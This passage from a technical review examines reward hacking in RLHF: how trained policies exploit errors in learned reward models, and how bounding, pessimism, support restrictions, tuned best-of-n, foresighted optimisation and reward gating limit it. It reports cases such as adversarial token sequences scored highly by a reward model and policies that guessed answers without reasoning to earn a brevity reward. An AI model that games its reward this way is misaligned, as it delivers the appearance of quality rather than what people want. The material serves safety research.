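Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that the Starling 7B reward model rated highly, to find extreme scores that ordinary sampling would miss. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama 2's answers, but Llama 2 would almost never have written it. Using it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out worse cases.

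### What bounding the reward changes

Bounding each answer's score rules this strategy out. With scores between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0003 allows a gain of at most 0.012. The log-sigmoid reward also rules it out because it has an upper limit.

The developer must bound each answer's score, not the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a sigmoid to the policy's average reward and then subtracts the KL penalty. Rare answers with extreme scores can still raise that average without limit, but beyond a certain point, raising it further adds little to the objective. With heavy-tailed errors, nearly optimal policies therefore keep the KL divergence close to zero and barely improve the true reward.

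Bounding the reward can also introduce error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits depend on rare, very large gains and losses. If the developer clips its reward, the agent receives no greater penalty for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Nor does bounding prevent overoptimisation at a substantial KL divergence, as the earlier results for PAR at small β show.

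### Keeping the policy within familiar answers

A KL or χ² penalty discourages every unusual answer, including those that the reward model can score accurately. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead restrict the policy to the kind of text in the reward model's training data. They train the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in that data. A token counts as supported if the predicted distribution gives it a positive probability given the preceding text.

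During policy training, the method changes the value estimates, which predict the total future reward after each token. It gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward for any step, while supported tokens keep their usual estimates. Dai and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges for γ below 1, and that the policy then improves steadily until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens. For such a policy, the method doesn't change the estimates for supported tokens, so it doesn't penalise unusual but supported answers.

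These guarantees apply to the learned reward, and only experiments connect them to the true reward. In one experiment, the reward model agreed with a larger "gold" model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on 58.1% of those involving unsupported answers. The share of unsupported answers grew during ordinary RLHF, so training moved the policy toward answers that the reward model judged only slightly more accurately than chance.

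Even so, an accuracy of 76% still allows errors within the supported text. If D appears in the comparisons, however rarely, all its tokens are supported and it keeps its score of 6. Without a KL penalty, the best supported policy would then always give D. If D contains an unsupported token, the method excludes it. The theory also requires some tokens to have a probability of exactly zero. A language model's softmax output never produces this, so in practice the result depends on the cut-off below which a probability is treated as zero.

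This method is similar to changing the reward. The developer decides before training which tokens are supported, so ending an answer at its first unsupported token and giving it the lowest possible reward would have much the same effect.

Gradient regularisation, described earlier, changes the training process instead. It outperformed a KL penalty in reported experiments, but these do not establish a bound on true reward.

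### The example at each method's best setting

The next table shows each method at the setting that produces the highest average true reward in the four-answer example, to allow for differences in scale. For both sigmoid methods, the comparison answer has a reward of 1.

| Method | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.65 |
| Raw reward, KL penalty | β about 4.5 | 0.71 |
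| Centred sigmoid (PAR), KL penalty | β about 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Centred log-sigmoid, KL penalty | β about 0.32 | 1.19 |
| Quantiles, KL penalty | β about 0.14 | 1.39 |
| Raw reward, χ² penalty | λ just below 0.93 | 1.19 |

The modified rewards do better because they reduce D's lead over C more than they reduce C's lead over A. The policy can then move a long way from A to C before D becomes common. With the raw reward, any β low enough to make the policy strongly favour C makes it favour D far more.

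The example illustrates this mechanism but does not rank the methods, because small changes to it alter the results considerably. If the comparison answer's reward were 2 instead of 1, PAR's best result would fall from 0.99 to 0.77. If D's score of 6 had been accurate, the methods that reduce its lead would have slowed the policy's progress toward the best answer. Choosing the best β also requires the true reward. A developer who used the learned reward instead would pick a value close to zero and get D every time.

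Developers usually combine the two approaches. Most of the reward modifications described so far were tested with a KL penalty, with PET the main exception. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. The KL penalty works best when bad answers are rare under the reference policy, even if the reward model is confident about them. Pessimism can lower the score of a bad answer that is common, provided the uncertainty estimate reveals the error.

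The final table lists what the main theorems prove. "Learned" means the guarantee holds for the learned reward, however wrong that reward is.

| Method | What is proved | About which reward | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt baselines and potential-based shaping | The best policy stays the same | Learned | With γ = 1, the potential is zero for complete answers |
| Scores between 0 and 1, KL penalty | No answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as common | Neither; the limit is on probabilities | Training reaches the exact optimum |
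| Centred log-sigmoid | The optimum samples reference answers conditional on their being good | Learned | Bradley–Terry model; exact optimum |
| Quantile calibration | The optimum is best for KL-penalised win rate | Learned | Exact quantiles; one sampled answer |
| Subtracting an error limit Γ | Regret is at most twice the comparison policy's average Γ, without a KL penalty | True | Γ is at least as large as the error on every answer the policy might give |
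| PET | Regret against other best-of-n policies shrinks like 1/√N for N comparisons | True | Bradley–Terry model; coverage; an unproved swap of minimum and maximum |
| RPO | Regret shrinks like 1/√N for N comparisons | True | Bradley–Terry model; coverage; a convex set of reward models |
| PBRR with its exploration rule | Regret summed over T rounds grows like √T | True | Bradley–Terry model; reward linear in known features |
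| KL penalty | Average reward is at least the KL-penalised learned reward | True, if the errors are within the adversary's limits | Σ π_ref·exp(e/β) is at most 1 |
| KL penalty with harmless errors | True reward grows without limit as β falls | True | Errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward |
| χ² penalty | A lower bound on the gain over the reference policy | True | A known correlation ρ; no answers that the reference policy never gives |
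| Worst case over correlated rewards | The largest gain that ρ alone can guarantee | True | The same as for the χ² penalty |
| Behaviour-supported optimisation | Steady improvement up to the best supported policy | Learned | γ below 1; exact values; known support |

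## When do the assumptions behind the guarantees fail?

Most of the bounds on true reward assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the data has good coverage, and that the reward model can represent what people want. They also assume a single learned reward that stays fixed while the policy trains. Any of these assumptions can fail, and collecting more comparisons does not always help.

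### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

A modified reward would be completely safe if no change of policy could raise it while lowering the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable relative to a set of policies if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, a definition restated in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026). Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent (they rank all policies identically) or one of them is trivial (it rates all policies the same).

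For a single prompt, the proof is short. Treat each reward as a list of scores, one per answer, and subtract the list's average from every score, which does not affect how the reward ranks policies. Call the results a for the learned reward and b for the true reward, and let θ be the angle between them. Now change the policy's probabilities by a small multiple of

d = a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖.

The entries of d sum to zero, so the probabilities still sum to one. The average learned reward changes in proportion to a·d = ‖a‖(1 − cos θ), and the average true reward changes in proportion to b·d = −‖b‖(1 − cos θ). Unless θ is zero, the average learned reward rises and the average true reward falls. If θ is zero, one list is a positive multiple of the other, so the rewards are equivalent.

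Suppose a correction lowers D's learned reward from 6 to −2.9, only 0.1 above its true reward. Moving probability from A to C and D, so that C rises from 19% under the reference policy to 33.75% and D from 1% to 11%, raises the average learned reward by 0.005 and lowers the average true reward by 0.005. The rewards are therefore hackable, although the loss is tiny. Hackability requires only that some change of policy raises the average learned reward and lowers the average true reward. The size of the loss doesn't matter, nor does whether training would lead to that change, so the theorem does not contradict the regret bounds.

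The theorem may not apply if the set of policies is restricted. Skalse and colleagues proved that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies and for finite sets of stochastic ones. If the policy must always give the same answer, only the order of the four scores matters, so any learned reward for D below A's score of 0 is good enough. Forbidding D also works, because the learned reward is exact for the other answers. Limiting the KL divergence does not prevent hacking, because it still allows small changes to the policy in every direction. It can only limit how much those changes reduce the true reward.

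### Two true rewards that fit the same comparisons

Suppose annotators compare only answers A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A fourth answer, D, could have a true reward of −3 or 6. Every observed comparison has the same probability in both cases, so the developer cannot tell which is true, however many comparisons of A, B and C they collect.

Any modification computed from these data alone is the same in both cases, and so is the policy trained on it. Assume there is no KL penalty, and let p be the probability that this policy gives D. If D is terrible, the best policy always gives C, and the trained policy's regret is at least 5p. If D is excellent, the best policy always gives D, and the regret is at least 4(1 − p). The larger of these two bounds is smallest at p = 4/9, where both are about 2.2, so no method that uses only these data can guarantee a lower regret in both cases.

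Pessimism sets p close to zero. In both cases, the policy can then match one that always gives C, but if D is excellent, it scores 4 points less than one that always gives D. The regret bound allows for this loss because it includes D's large uncertainty whenever the comparison policy gives D.

Even one new comparison would help. If an annotator compares D with C once, D wins 0.7% of the time if it is terrible and 98% of the time if it is excellent. A policy that always gives the winner has an expected regret of at most 0.07. Assuming a linear reward could also determine D's score, but comparisons among A, B and C may not show whether that assumption holds for D.

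Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, studied the same problem with agents in simple games and simulated robots. When an agent receives an unexpected reward, their method forecasts the policies that would result from training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if including it would lead to a policy with a lower return, according to the agent's current estimates. If those estimates are within ε of the true return for both policies, accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε. This limit applies to each experience separately, so the losses could add up.

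The agent needs initial data without reward hacking, because otherwise it cannot use its estimates to distinguish progress from exploitation. The researchers collected these data from versions of the four games without the exploit. Random behaviour was enough for the three robot tasks because it rarely triggered the exploit. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks.

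### When people do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

Some departures from the model do little harm. If annotators are equally noisy on all pairs, so that an answer's chance of winning is σ(c·gap) with c below 1, the fitted reward approaches c times the true reward. This has the same effect as a larger KL penalty.

Disagreement among annotators can reverse a ranking. Suppose 70% of annotators rate answer X one point above answer Y, while the other 30% rate Y four points above X. Even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, X wins 51.7% of comparisons and the fitted reward puts it 0.07 points ahead, but Y is 0.5 points better when averaged over annotators. Collecting more comparisons does not correct the error, because the estimate converges to 0.07.

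Preferences can also form a cycle. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can represent those preferences, so regret in true reward is undefined. A developer could instead maximise the win rate against the reference policy, which is defined for any pattern of preferences, but this would still favour X over Y.

The reward model may also be unable to represent the true reward. For example, if it can only multiply an answer's length by a weight w per 100 words, no w gives answers of 100, 200 and 300 words their true rewards of 0, 1 and −3.

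| Share of comparisons between 100 and 200 words | Share between 200 and 300 words | Fitted w with unlimited data | Length with the highest learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.66 | 300 words |
| 50% | 50% | −0.51 | 100 words |

All three lengths appear in the data, but the best one can never score highest. A developer could detect this by checking predictions separately for each pair of lengths. In the first row, the reward model gives the longer answer a 66% chance of winning in each comparison. The longer answer actually wins 73% of comparisons between 100 and 200 words but only 2% of those between 200 and 300.

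These failures weaken the guarantee for pessimism. Suppose the error on an answer can be as large as Γ(y) + b(y), where Γ is the developer's error limit and b is the amount that the limit misses. The three-part proof then gives

regret ≤ 2·E_πc[Γ] + E_πc[b] + E_π̂[b],

where π_c is the comparison policy and π̂ the trained policy. More data may shrink Γ, but the learned reward approaches the wrong function, so b does not vanish. The last term also averages over the trained policy's answers, which pessimism was supposed to avoid. If Γ is zero for D, for example, then b is 9, and the bound grows with the probability that training gives to D.

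### When does more optimisation stop helping?

A developer with an imperfect reward could stop optimising when the true reward peaks. This would be easier if the true reward had only one turning point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem guaranteeing this for policies controlled by a single setting θ, such as n in best-of-n.

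Like Balashankar and colleagues, they use evenly spread quantiles u of the learned reward. The theorem has two conditions on the probability density p_θ(u).

- For any two answers, raising θ must increase the odds of the higher-scoring one over the lower-scoring one.
- The rate at which log p_θ(u) changes with θ must increase with u.

Best-of-n, where the density is n·u^(n−1), meets both conditions. The average of any bounded true reward therefore either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point, by the theorem.

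This is false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the learned reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. With best-of-n, the average true reward is

0.8^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

It rises from 0.30 at n = 1 to 0.39 at n = 2, falls to 0.03 at n = 25, then rises to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with θ.

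For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward rises with the learned reward up to some quantile q and falls after it. Integration by parts gives the rate at which the average true reward changes with n:

∫ r*′(u)·(−log u)·u^n du, for u from 0 to 1,

where r*′(u) is the slope of the true reward. Dividing by q^n does not affect the sign. As n grows, (u/q)^n shrinks below q, where the slope is positive, and grows above q, where it is negative. The total can therefore change from positive to negative but never back. The four-answer example has this shape, since the true reward rises from A to C and drops at D. Its average true reward under best-of-n peaks at n = 7.

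To find the turning point, Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which needs a sample of answers with both learned and true rewards. For best-of-n, it looks for the n at which

∫ r*(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

The left side of the equation is the derivative of the average true reward. It is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so solving the equation is not enough to find a maximum. With the same sample, a developer could estimate the average true reward at every n and choose the n with the highest estimate.

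HedgeTune also works for two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), so a small λ weakens the selection. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the best. If the learned reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average reward. A developer can therefore use it to approximate KL-penalised training at different strengths without retraining the policy.

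In one test, the learned reward was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a prompt. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on choices made by another reward model, which stood in for the true reward. Tuning found the peak when the true reward rose and then fell with more optimisation, but when the two rewards conflicted throughout, the best choice was not to optimise.

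### How much information does a very capable optimiser need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment completely and maximises a learned reward without limit. The developer must fix this reward before the agent learns about the environment. The learned reward and the true reward both depend only on outcomes, and the true reward lies between −1 and 1.

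Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum information about the true reward, in bits, that the learned reward must contain for the agent to earn an average true reward of at least V:

information ≥ (1/p)·KL(Bernoulli(V)‖Bernoulli(V₀)).

A Bernoulli(V) variable is 1 with probability V and 0 otherwise. V₀ is the highest average true reward that can be obtained by maximising a reward that contains no information about what people want, plus half the standard deviation of that result. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

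With V = 0.5, V₀ = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the learned reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so a developer with no other source of information would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

A simple case explains the factor 1/p. If the outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups and only one group turns out to be attainable, the agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest learned reward. The developer does not know in advance which group it will be, so many of the groups need a highest-scoring outcome that is good. Learning about one group reveals nothing about the others.

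The theorem assumes that outcomes have independent true rewards, so a reward model cannot generalise from one to another. It also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. In a second version, all outcomes in a known group share the same true reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. If some group is easy to reach, the bound may be only a few bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would remain tiny for an agent that maintains a company's software, but they assume that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. As an illustration, they suggest that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, but they did not measure this.

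For a language model answering one prompt, the outcome could be the answer itself. The policy can produce any answer, so p is 1 and the bound is small. The bound becomes harder to meet when the reward depends on consequences that are hard to predict.

Theorem 3 shows the benefit of limiting optimisation with a KL penalty. No matter how few bits the developer can communicate, some learned reward and KL penalty together outperform the best policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. The result requires that policies tied for best without that information sometimes differ in true reward. The theorem doesn't show how to find the reward or the penalty. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the reward as the agent acts, but do not prove that this would avoid the problem.

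### When the reward model and the policy train in turn

Updating the reward can also fail. One example is the earlier reward model that uses only length, retrained each round on comparisons between the current policy's answers and 200-word reference answers. If the policy writes 300 words, annotators almost always prefer the reference, so the fitted weight becomes −4 and the next policy writes 100 words. Annotators then prefer the longer reference 73% of the time, so the weight becomes 1 and the policy returns to 300 words, repeating the cycle without ever settling on 200.

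*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a related failure in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce those errors. The paper attributes this to ordinary training, which treats the reward model as fixed even though the policy's answers will change it.

Suppose retraining always finds the reward model's best fit to the current policy's answers. If the policy takes this into account, its gradient is the same as in ordinary KL-penalised training on the reward

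r̂(y) + g·I(y).

I(y) describes how the reward model's parameters would change if answer y had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the average score of the policy's answers. An answer therefore gets a bonus if retraining on it would raise that average, and a penalty if retraining would lower it.

Computing this term exactly is too expensive for a large model. For a reward model trained by squared error on true rewards, Gauthier and colleagues simplify it to

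−(r̂(y) − r*(y))·‖∇r̂(y)‖²,

where ∇r̂(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. This lowers overrated answers and raises underrated ones, most strongly where training on the answer would change its score the most. They call training with such a correction foresighted policy optimisation. Since the simplified term requires the true reward, another version estimates it from how the reward model's scores changed between its last two checkpoints.

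The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit but is generally untrue of large neural networks. It also does not prove that the exact correction raises the true reward. A policy optimised to account for retraining still maximises the learned reward, so it could gain reward from answers that lead the next reward model to overrate it.

In a ten-dimensional simulation, ordinary training approached the best policy and then drifted away, while training with the simplified correction reached it. Ordinary training did better when the reward model had more capacity to represent the true reward.

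Gauthier and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, using another model's preferences in place of people's. A separate model judged answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Excluding ties, the correction that used the stand-in preferences beat ordinary iterative training in 63% of comparisons, and the version based on checkpoints did so in 55%. The checkpoint version tied in 374 of its 817 comparisons. Part of the larger gain may come from using the stand-in preferences to choose answers, which ordinary training did not do.

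### When several rewards are combined

Developers often add a reward for brevity or speed to one for correctness. Li and colleagues show that the sum can give the policy a wrong training signal even when each reward measures exactly what it should.

In their theoretical model, one strategy always earns the auxiliary reward, such as brevity, and satisfies both rewards with probability η. The other strategy pursues the primary reward, such as correctness. It also satisfies both with probability η, and otherwise earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ. Let f(0) be the combined reward for satisfying neither and f(1) the combined reward for satisfying exactly one. If the combination treats the rewards symmetrically, the auxiliary strategy's average lead is

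(1 − η)(1 − ρ)·(f(1) − f(0)).

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and satisfying one reward scores higher than satisfying neither. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the auxiliary strategy from any starting policy. They analyse the average update and ignore sampling noise.

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a simple sum, the auxiliary strategy earns 1.10 and the primary strategy 1.01. If the true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the auxiliary strategy earns 0.19 and the primary strategy 0.83. Summing log-sigmoid-transformed rewards, as Wang and colleagues proposed, would not help, because when each reward has only two values and both use the same comparison score, the transformed sum ranks outcomes exactly as the plain sum does.

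Lowering the weight on the auxiliary reward is also an unreliable way to limit its influence under GRPO. If no answer in a group is correct, only the auxiliary reward distinguishes the answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the weight, however small, and restores the auxiliary reward's full influence.

Li and colleagues instead propose trust-anchored gating, which counts the auxiliary reward A only when the answer also earns the primary reward P:

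P·(1 + λA)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a correct but long answer earns 0.5, a correct and brief one earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0. In the same theoretical model, GRPO converges to the primary strategy for any positive λ if ρ is positive and η is below 1.

They tested this on mathematics problems, with an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

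| Training reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 58.1% | 175 |

The policies trained on weighted sums learned to guess an answer without showing any reasoning. In another test, the auxiliary reward favoured negative answers, although only about 5% of correct answers were negative. A weight of 0.1 on that reward did little harm to the 4-billion-parameter model but made the 1.7-billion-parameter model give negative answers almost every time. Gating preserved accuracy at both sizes.

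If the developer does not know which reward to treat as primary, the method trains briefly on each reward alone and chooses the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. The method chose correctness in every test, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. The primary reward in these experiments was an automatic correctness check. If it were a learned reward that overrated D, gating would still favour D.
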